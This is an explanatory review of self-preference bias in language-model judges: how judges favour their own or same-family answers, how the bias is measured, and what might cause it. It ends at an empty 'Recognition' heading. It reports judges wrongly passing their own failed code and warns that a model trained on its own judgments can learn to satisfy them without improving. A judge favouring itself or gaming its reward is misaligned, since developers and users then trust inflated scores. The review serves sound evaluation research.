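# When language-model judges favour their own answers: the conditions that strengthen or weaken self-preference

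## Language-model judges and what self-preference means

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades or compares answers, usually ones that other language models wrote. It receives a question, one or more answers, and instructions on what counts as good, and it returns a score, a choice or a label, sometimes with an explanation. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the appeal of these judges to the faults of two older methods. Expert graders are thorough but slow and expensive. Automatic metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text are cheap, but they miss most of what makes a story or a set of instructions good.

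Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers, or score them higher, whether or not they deserve it. It is a practical worry because the strong models people pick as judges are often the models they want to rank.

Many public comparisons of models now rely on language-model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists among them AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, Arena-Hard, and WildBench, which takes its prompts from real users. Companies also use judges to evaluate the output of their own products. Scores on such leaderboards are close, so a small bias can change the order. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbouring models in a snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten. In the study's own, separate panel of judges, favouritism averaged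 6.7 points. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants.

Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores higher. A program can check a mathematics result or run tests on code, but most other work has no such check, so a judge scores it instead. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. The reward in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) comes partly from a judge that scores each output from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, with rule-based checks on some of the data to stop the model from gaming the judge.

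Sometimes the judge is a copy of the model being trained. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial model. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a copy of the model compares pairs of the model's own lines of reasoning. Each line of reasoning receives a reward for the share of comparisons it wins, plus a reward for the final result. Because the same model wrote every candidate, a uniform preference for its own text would not change which one wins, but mistakes the judge shares with the model would still affect the comparisons. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a model gets better at satisfying its own preferences without getting better at the task.

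### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Two invented models, Alder and Birch, answer the question "How many days will February have in 2100?" Alder correctly writes, "28. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it." Birch writes, "29, because every fourth year is a leap year."

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers and names the better one or declares a tie. A sound judge names Alder's. Gu and colleagues describe variants that forbid ties and others that split them into "both good" and "both bad". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the format scales poorly, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs for every question.

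In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. It might give Alder a 9 out of 10 and, in a separate call, give Birch a 2. This needs only one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues caution that separate scores can miss small differences between answers and can shift when the judge changes, so an answer that gets a 6 from one judge may get an 8 from another. This makes self-preference harder to measure, because a judge that scores its own answer generously may score every answer generously.

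In rubric grading, the judge gets a list of criteria and marks each as met or not met. For the February question, the criteria might be that the answer gives 28 days, states the correct rule for century years, and uses no more than two sentences. Alder's answer meets all three, while Birch's meets only the last. The final score is the share of criteria met, often weighted. HealthBench has 48,562 such criteria across 5,000 test cases, and some are negative, so an answer loses points by meeting them. Narrow criteria leave less room for the judge's taste but do not remove it, and if Birch were the judge, it could still wrongly mark its own answer as stating the correct rule.

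Any of these formats can include a reference answer for the judge to use as the standard of correctness. Some researchers also have the judge rank a set of answers in a single call, which amounts to many pairwise comparisons.

### Legitimate, harmful and family preference

When the invented models Alder and Birch judge the two February answers, each picks its own. Alder's choice is legitimate self-preference because its answer is the better one, while Birch's is harmful self-preference because its answer is the worse one. Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, drew this distinction using tasks with known answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and code. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so the better answer was not a matter of opinion.

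Family preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from other models by the same developer. Suppose Birch's developer also makes a smaller model, Birch Mini. If Birch Mini is the judge and picks Birch's "29" while judges from other developers pick "28", it is favouring its family, even though it wrote neither answer. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compared judges' scores with human ratings of the same answers. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models from the same developer, higher than the human ratings warranted.

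Papers define self-preference differently. Pombal and colleagues reserve "self-preference bias" for the unjust part of a judge's preference for its own answers, while Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues use "self-preference" for any case in which a judge picks its own answer. Papers also differ in whether their figures for a judge's model family include the judge itself. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge grade its own answers, so their result covers only other models in its family. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, include the judge's own answers and acknowledge that their family figure cannot separate a preference for those answers from a preference for its relatives' answers.

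A judge that often chooses its own answers may do so because they are better. Suppose Alder gets 90 of 100 questions right and Birch gets 50, with Alder's errors split evenly between the questions Birch gets right and those it gets wrong. Then only Alder is right on 45 questions, and only Birch is right on 5. If Alder judges these 50 questions flawlessly, it chooses itself 90% of the time, and every one of those choices is legitimate. If Birch judges the same questions and chooses itself 15 times, its rate is only 30%, but at least 10 of those 15 choices are harmful, because Birch's answer is the correct one on only 5 of the questions.

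Real models show a similar pattern. Ansari and colleagues had eight models from 2026 answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of competitors. The other judges largely agreed, ranking those answers about one place lower on average, near second out of eight. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answers above only 30.2% of competitors, but still ranked them 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did, a difference the raw count doesn't show. The other judges are also models, and the team had not finished a blinded physician review, so the panel's agreement is only a proxy for quality.

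Awuni and colleagues ran into the same problem with model families. When they compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families showed favouritism, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Any fair measure of self-preference needs some outside check on answer quality, and most of the disagreement in this field is about which check to use.

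### Position bias

Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, can also look like self-preference. If Birch, as judge, always chose the first answer, it would appear to have total self-preference when its own answers came first and none when they came second.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of answers affects a judge's verdict by showing judges two similar answers from GPT-3.5 in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. The test was hard, since even people sometimes could not tell the answers apart.

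Newer judges are less biased by answer order on average, but they vary widely. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on human-labelled pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which gave one slot about 69% of the wins. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, so running the same prompt again would not have exposed the bias.

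Position bias depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed fairly little of it in that study, at 4.1 points, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model strongly favoured the second answer on a set of news summaries. Of the 908 pairs where the order affected its verdict, it chose the second answer in both orders for 794 and the first answer in both orders for one. How close the answers were in quality may explain part of the difference. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are similar in quality.

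The standard remedy is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and merge the verdicts, but researchers merge them differently. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and treat everything else as a tie. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues also count a win when the other order produces a tie, and declare a tie only when both orders produce ties or the two orders produce different winners. A judge that picks its own answer in one order and calls a tie in the other therefore counts as preferring itself under Chen's rule but not under Zheng's. Self-preference rates from two papers may differ just because the papers use different merging rules.

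Swapping the order also loses information. In the panel of older open-weight models that Awuni and colleagues studied, 55.4% of pairs got opposite winners in the two orders. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself half the time, so a higher rate means order was influencing the verdicts. Counting those pairs as ties cancels the position effect, but it also hides any real favouritism in more than half the data. Pointwise scoring, which rates each answer separately, avoids the effect of which answer comes first, but not every effect of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines whether the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores affects the result, and rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

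### The first reports

Zheng and colleagues wrote the paper that made language-model judges popular, and it also introduced the idea that these judges favour their own answers. They built MT-Bench from 80 two-turn questions and compared model verdicts with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). The team also looked for "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology. Compared with human verdicts, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher win rate, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

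Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the judges had a self-bias. They noted that the differences were small, the data were limited, and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test was difficult because it was hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues later described the study as claiming self-bias, a stronger claim than Zheng and colleagues had made.

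*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested self-preference with news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two collections, then judged the summaries both in pairs and one at a time. In pairs, all three favoured their own summaries, most strongly against those written by people. Comparing the judges' scores can reveal disagreement without human ratings. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about which of their summaries were better, their preference scores for their own summaries would add up to 1. The sum was higher, so the two judges disagreed, each in its own favour, but this does not show which of them was wrong.

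The evidence was weaker for some judges than for others. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's verdict in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so averaging over both orders left little evidence of what Llama 2 preferred. Llama 2 also gave similar scores to every source when it rated summaries one at a time. The paper is best known for its causal claim linking self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text.

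Researchers have since varied the kind of task and the judge's size, ability and model family. They have also varied whether the judge compares answers in pairs or scores them one at a time, whether it is given a reference answer or a rubric, and whether it reasons before its verdict. Their results conflict in places, often because some studies count every time a judge picks its own answer, while others count only the times that choice was wrong.

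## Telling favouritism apart from quality and from guessing

A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, because the judge favours itself, or because it can't tell which answer is better and is guessing. Researchers have proposed five main measures for distinguishing these cases, and a judge can look biased on one and fair on another.

### Correct answers as the check

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues took their checkable tasks from the benchmarks MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short Python programs, checked by running tests). The judges were 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Using the same rivals matters because a judge will rightly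 pick its own answers more often against weak opponents than against strong ones.

The study reports three figures for each judge. Let n be the number of comparisons and s the number in which the judge picks its own answer. The self-preference ratio is the share of all comparisons that it awards to itself:

SPR = s / n

The other two figures use only comparisons in which exactly one answer is correct. Let a be the number of times the judge picks its own correct answer, b the number of times it picks its own wrong answer, and w the number of comparisons in which its own answer is the wrong one. The legitimate ratio is the share of the judge's self-choices that are right. The harmful propensity is the share of its losing comparisons that it awards to itself anyway:

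LSPR = a / (a + b)

HSPP = b / w

The team calculates both against each rival and averages over the seven.

The legitimate ratio reflects a judge's ability more than its fairness. In the earlier example, only Alder is right on 45 of the 50 questions and only Birch is right on the other 5. If Alder picks itself every time without reading either answer, its legitimate ratio is still 45/50, or 90%, but its harmful propensity is 5/5, or 100%. The result was similar for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. Its legitimate ratio was 96.57%, so it was nearly always right to pick itself, but its harmful propensity was 86%, so it usually picked itself even when it was wrong.

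The harmful propensity covers only questions that the judge got wrong, so it doesn't count a judge's preference for its own correct answers as favouritism. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution either, so some of its wrong choices will be guesses. Others will come from repeating a mistake, since a judge that miscalculated when it answered may miscalculate again when it grades, and would then accept the same wrong result from any model.

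The harmful propensity of a judge that only guesses depends on how it guesses. If it picks at random in each order of presentation, it chooses its own wrong answer both times in a quarter of cases. The merging rule turns split verdicts into ties, so its harmful propensity is 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, because its verdicts always split and become ties.

### Subtracting an outside verdict

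In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues use "gold judgments" for tasks without a known result. Each gold judgment is the majority verdict of three models from outside the families under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They use 500 examples each from AlpacaEval, the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA and a set of German-to-English translations. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons the judge awards to itself minus the share the three models award to the judge.

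In one of their comparisons, the gold panel changes which way the bias seems to run. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the gold panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it slightly underrated its own answers. Without the panel, it would have seemed to favour itself slightly, because the Llama model gave it only 50.0% on the same pairs.

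The formula behind the score starts from a standard model of pairwise choice. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives its own answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a difference in merit into a probability of winning. An unbiased judge picks the answer with probability σ(δ), and the biased one with probability σ(δ + b). With E for the average over all questions,

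DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

When b is small and unrelated to the quality gap, this is roughly the average bias multiplied by the average slope of σ. The slope is steepest when two answers are equally good, so scores from different pairings are hard to compare. Between equally good answers, a bias of 0.4 raises the win rate of the judge's answer from 50% to 60%, a DBG score of about 10 points. If the judge's answer would win 88% of the time on quality alone (δ = 2), the same bias raises its win rate to 92%, a score of about 4.

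The experiments also depart from the formula by counting whole wins. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over both orders and count a win for whichever answer gets more than half. If a judge gave its own answer 51% on every question, its answers would win every comparison. They treat the count as an approximation to the formula. The approximation is reasonable when a judge's probabilities vary widely, but poor when they stay near 50%.

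The measure depends on the gold panel. On 100 AlpacaEval instructions, the panel gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a 66% win rate over the 8-billion-parameter version, and human annotators gave it 63%. The panel and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the 100 items, but their disagreements mostly cancelled out, which is enough for a measure based on win rates. However, the check covered only one pair of models, which differed greatly in size, and a three-point error would be larger than some of the scores in the paper, such as the 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

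Ansari and colleagues compare each judge's ranking of its own answers with the other judges' rankings of them, so they need no separate panel. They call this measure Answer Rank Bias. They also report a version based on scores, but it makes a judge that scores everyone generously look self-preferring. Rankings avoid this problem because a judge can't move every answer up. The comparison between judges that Awuni and colleagues use for model families also needs no gold score for each answer.

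None of these subtractions corrects for guessing. Suppose a weak model's answers are better than a strong rival's in 10% of comparisons, and the weak model, as judge, picks winners at random. It picks its own answer 50% of the time, so its DBG score is 40 points even though it has no preference.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to control for quality by matching answers before the judge compares them. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded every answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The team averaged the two graders' scores and treated two answers to the same question as equal if their averages differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, both answers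 recommended cleaning a showerhead with a plastic bag full of vinegar, in slightly different words.

Each judge then compared its own answers with others of equal quality, in both orders. Let ρ be the share of these pairs in which it picked its own answer both times. The baseline, ρ₀, comes from pairs in which both answers are by other models and all three answers, including the judge's own, are close in quality. For each such pair the team designates one answer as the target, and ρ₀ is the share of cases in which the judge picks the target both times. The bias is the difference:

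β = ρ − ρ₀

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β is 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest β, −0.229, because it picked its own answer in 19.3% of equal pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three had a β near zero.

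This design handles guessing fairly well. A judge that guesses at random does so on both kinds of pair, so the subtraction removes the effect. Yang and colleagues also test for basic competence. Given 100 pairs whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points, a judge should pick the better answer at least 80% of the time. If it doesn't, they attribute any apparent neutrality to chance.

Differences in quality are harder to remove. The two graders differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers count as equal. Averaging their scores reduces the noise, but many "equal" pairs must still contain a better answer. Three experts sorted answers from deliberately close cases into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. The main conclusions also held when the team varied the margin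 from 0 to 0.75. Neither check rules out a systematic error that the two graders share. If both underrate one model's way of answering, that model will look biased whenever it judges its own answers correctly.

The baseline doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The formula includes every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders always scores one hit out of two. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its taste. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and always writes the longer answer itself has a ρ of 1, a ρ₀ of 0.5 and a large β of 0.5, although it would have picked the same text whoever wrote it.

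A negative value can reflect inconsistent verdicts as well as a preference for the rival's answers. The rate ρ counts only firm choices of the judge's own answer, so a verdict that changes with the order of the answers lowers ρ as much as a firm choice of the rival's answer.

### Ratios and differences

Some judges over-credit everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore divide a judge's leniency towards itself by its leniency towards unrelated models. They work with rubrics whose criteria a program can check, drawn from IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions such as "no commas", and from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where each test becomes a criterion. Let O(J, G) be the rate at which judge J over-credits model G: of the criteria that G's answers fail, the share that J marks as met. Then

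HSPP ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G

The average leaves out models from the judge's own family, so that family preference doesn't hide self-preference. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to its own answers and to those of models from other families.

A ratio and a difference can rank the same judges in opposite orders. Suppose one judge wrongly passes 10% of its own failed answers and 0.5% of other models' failed answers. The ratio of the two rates is 20, and the difference is 9.5 percentage points. A second judge wrongly passes 60% of its own failed answers and 50% of other models', so its ratio is 1.2 and its difference is 10 points. The first judge is far more selective in its leniency, but the second gives itself slightly more extra passes relative to other models, 10 per 100 failed answers compared with 9.5.

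This happens in the real data as well. On LiveCodeBench, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B passed 19.9% of its own failed tests and 3.3% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 5.97 and a gap of 16.6 points. Llama 4 Maverick passed 77.8% of its own and 57.9% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 1.34 and a gap of 19.9 points. GPT-5 had the highest ratio and the largest gap, at 20.15 and 36.1 points, passing 38.0% of its own and 1.9% of the others.

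Ratios also become unstable when failures are rare. On IFEval, GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and, as judge, wrongly marked seven of them as passed. Its ratio is 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so it could be judging itself either much more harshly or much more leniently than it judges others.

The ratio controls for general leniency, but it compares failures on different questions. A strong model tends to fail only on hard problems, where its mistakes may be subtle, while a weak model's mistakes may be obvious to any judge. To test this, Pombal and colleagues looked at coding tests that two models of similar ability had both failed. On the 209 tests failed by both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 was still 5.45 times as likely to pass its own code. This is good evidence that question difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect, but weaker evidence of favouritism, because two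 programs can fail the same test through different mistakes, and GPT-5 may find its own mistake more convincing because it follows from its own reasoning.

### Subtracting what the judge would give anyone

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, bring guessing into the measurement directly. They start by splitting a judge's overall bias into two parts. Let Acc be the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win. Let LSP be the average probability the judge gives its own answer when it deserves to win, and ILSP the average probability when it deserves to lose. The judge awards itself Acc·LSP + (1−Acc)·ILSP in total. Subtracting the share it deserves leaves

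Bias = (1−Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1−LSP)

The first term is credit the judge hasn't earned, and the second is merit it fails to recognise.

Take 100 comparisons with Acc = 0.7, ILSP = 0.5 and LSP = 0.9. The judge deserves to win 70 and recognises 90% of those, which makes 63. It deserves to lose 30 but awards itself half of them, another 15. It ends up with 78 wins instead of 70:

Bias = 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08

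The DBG score estimates this quantity. Because it is a net figure, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If LSP fell to about 0.79, the judge would miss 15 of its deserved wins and the bias would drop to zero, even though the judge would still award itself half the comparisons it should lose.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP, which is close to the harmful propensity of Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues but not interchangeable with it. Chen's team counts merged verdicts, while Roytburg's averages the judge's probabilities over both orders. A judge that guesses at random therefore scores 25% on harmful propensity and 50% on ILSP. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the original study reports 86% and the rerun 54.1%.

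The new step is a control group. Suppose Birch answered a question wrongly and Alder answered it correctly. The team looks for a third model, say Cedar, that also got the question wrong. Birch then judges two pairs: its own wrong answer against Alder's correct one, and Cedar's wrong answer against Alder's correct one. Cedar is the proxy. If Birch is merely guessing, it should be about as likely to pick Cedar's answer as its own. With s for the probability that the judge gives the first answer in a pair,

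excess self-preference = E[s(own answer, rival's answer) − s(proxy's answer, rival's answer)]

where the average covers questions on which the judge and the proxy both deserve to lose to the rival. When several models qualify as proxies, the team averages over them.

In the worked example, ILSP was 0.50. If the judge gives equally bad answers by other models a probability of 0.45, the excess is 0.05. The judge would have given 13.5 of its 15 unearned wins to another model in the same position, which leaves only 1.5 to attribute to favouritism.

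### How much remains

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to the setups of four earlier studies, including those of Wei-Lin Chen, Zhi-Yuan Chen and Panickssery, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. Their main figure is 89.6%, but the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the findings that stay statistically significant cover 89.6% of "total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most self-preference remains after the baseline is applied. The introduction instead attributes that 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion puts the part that exceeds the baseline at only 10.4%.

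The detailed results, which list each judge's harmful rate on each dataset before and after the subtraction, support the introduction and the conclusion. The average fall is 89.6% across 50 results, excluding the four for news summaries.

That figure is an average of percentages, some of which exceed 100% because the judge preferred the proxy's answer to its own. The probabilities are easier to interpret. Across those 50 results, judges gave their own inferior answers an average probability of 38.8% and other models' inferior answers about 34%, a difference of 4.8 points. Most of what earlier studies counted as harmful self-preference was therefore support that the judge would have given to any bad answer on the same question. But a large percentage fall was almost inevitable, because even a neutral guesser starts at 50% on this scale. If a judge had a sizeable preference for itself, its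 raw figure could still fall by 80%.

Of the 54 results, including the news summaries, 28 still show a statistically significant excess of self-preference. The largest is 23.3 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU. The size of the excess varies with the task and the judge, and a retest of prompted reasoning gave mixed results. The baseline also changes which judges look worst. On the coding tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of the 11 judges but the highest excess.

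### Objections to the proxy baseline

The proxy's answer and the judge's own answer are equally bad only in the sense that both lose to the same rival, and one may lose narrowly while the other loses badly. Roytburg and colleagues reply that the proxies are about as able as the judges they stand in for, citing a correlation of 0.85 between a judge's win rate and the average win rate of its proxies. Their abilities are similar because a much stronger model seldom fails on the same questions as the judge, so it seldom qualifies as a proxy.

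That reply works for averages over many questions, but it doesn't guarantee a fair match on each one, and the matching seems to have failed for the news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the proxies' summaries between 18 and 23 points more than their own. GPT-4's proxies were much newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have written better summaries that still lost to the rival's. In that case, the negative excess would reflect quality rather than a bias by GPT-4 against its own summaries.

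A second difficulty is that the judge and the proxy can give different wrong answers. Suppose Birch answers that February 2100 will have 29 days, and Cedar answers "30". As judge, Birch will probably reject "30" and may well choose "29" over Alder's correct "28". The baseline then records excess self-preference, although Birch would have chosen "29" whoever wrote it. To deal with this, Roytburg and colleagues reran the checkable tasks, first using only proxies that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and then using only the two proxies closest to the judge in accuracy.

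They describe the results as consistent with the main method. That is true for the judges with the clearest bias, Llama 3.3 70B and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which favour themselves under all three methods. Llama 3.3 70B's excess rises from 4.4 points with all proxies to 13.5 with proxies that made the same error, so agreement with its own wrong answer can't be the whole explanation. But four of the 11 judges switch between a positive and a negative excess depending on the method, so the baseline is better at identifying strong self-preference than at determining whether a weak bias is positive or negative.

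Using proxies from the judge's own model family could also make self-preference look smaller than it is. If a judge favours these models too, subtracting its support for them removes some of the favouritism the test is meant to measure. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without these proxies and found little change.

The remaining problems are harder to fix. Strong judges make few mistakes, so there are few cases to measure. The MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-72B rests on 20 incorrect examples. Roytburg and colleagues show that their estimates are stable regardless of the number of proxies per question, but extra proxies don't add new failures by the judge. On open-ended tasks, other models also decide which answers count as inferior. The three gold judges agree moderately well, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could still share the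 same preferences, and Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for future work.

The paper also offers a correlation as evidence that guessing drives the raw figures. Judges are about as uncertain when they assess their own bad answers as when they assess a proxy's, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is highest when a judge gives each answer 50% and falls as it leans either way, but entropy ignores the direction of the lean. If a judge gives its own bad answer 70% in one comparison and the proxy's bad answer 30% in another, the entropy is the same in both, even though the judge favours its own answer by 40 points. The correlation suggests that some questions are harder to judge than others, but it is little evidence for or against favouritism.

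The proxy baseline also doesn't separate a preference for oneself from a preference for a style of writing. A judge may prefer its own wrong answer to a proxy's because it is longer or more confident, and it might like the same style in an answer it didn't write. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removes style from the comparison. Ten models scored sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so there was no prose to recognise or prefer. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and for how strict each judge was. When the experimenters labelled selections of matched quality, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels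 were true.

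## Why a judge might favour its own text

Subtracting the effects of quality and guesswork shows how much favouritism is left, but not what causes it. Suppose Birch answers that February 2100 will have 29 days, then as judge picks that answer over Alder's correct "28". Birch may be guessing because it hasn't learned the rule for century years. It may have learned the wrong rule and made the same mistake twice. It may prefer its own sentence because it would have predicted the wording, which researchers call familiarity. Or it may detect that it wrote the sentence and favour it for that reason, which they call recognition.

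| Explanation | The bias should grow when | Rewording the judge's answer should | Changing only the author's name should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | the judge finds the question hard | change nothing | change nothing |
| Repeated mistake | the judge is confident of a wrong result | change nothing | change nothing |
| Familiarity | the judge finds its own text far more predictable than the rival's | reduce the bias | change nothing |
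| Recognition | the judge can easily tell the two texts apart | reduce the bias | move the bias to whichever text carries the judge's name |

A judge's own text is usually predictable to it, recognisable to it and consistent with its beliefs. Because these properties occur together, a correlation between self-preference and any one of them is only weak evidence of the cause. The most useful experiments change one property and hold the others constant.

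### Uncertainty and repeated mistakes

The proxy baseline of Roytburg and colleagues attributes most harmful self-preference to causes unrelated to authorship. The team's entropy result, the correlation of 0.85 between judges' uncertainty about their own wrong answers and about other models', points the same way. If a judge gives one of the two answers probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

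A 50–50 vote has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 vote has 0.47 bits.

The result fits guessing, because a judge that recognised its own answer might vote for it with more confidence. But entropy doesn't show which answer a vote favoured, and it would barely change with a bias as small as the one the study found. If every vote matched the study's averages, 34% for another model's wrong answer and 38.8% for the judge's own, the entropies would be 0.92 and 0.96 bits. So the result doesn't count against the other explanations.

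### Familiar text

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity summarises those probabilities for a whole passage, and a low value means that the model found the passage predictable. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if four tokens had been equally likely at each step. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it from tokens to which it gave high probability.

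Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference is a by-product of this. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's, the largest gap among eight judges.

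For the six open models among the eight, the team grouped the answer pairs by difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the voters'. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not they had written one of the answers. This suggests that their preference depended on predictability rather than authorship.

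This account has two problems. The team couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they never tested the explanation on the judge with the largest bias. And one of the four models that fit the pattern, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, even though they were more predictable to it than other text.

A judge may also favour its own text because it applies the same policy when judging as when writing. Wataoka and colleagues suggest this explanation for one of their GPT-4 examples, in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. A judge like this would favour any answer with the same caveat, whoever wrote it.

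Two newer studies used perplexity as a statistical control. In one, Awuni and colleagues found that a judge gave tokens in text from related models about twice the probability it gave tokens in other text. Controlling for this difference cut the estimated effect of a shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale, though the remaining effect was still statistically significant. They describe the drop as an association, not proof of cause. Models in a family may also share formatting habits and opinions, and the effects of anything that tends to accompany predictable text can be wrongly attributed to perplexity.

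Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar perplexity. They measured the ratio of how often a judge over-credits itself to how often it over-credits unrelated models. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The bias on code persisted after matching for perplexity, which is evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. But the matching was coarse, and even within this quarter a judge's own code may have been the most predictable. The figures for the other three quarters are unreliable because judges' own outputs rarely fell into them.

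### Recognition

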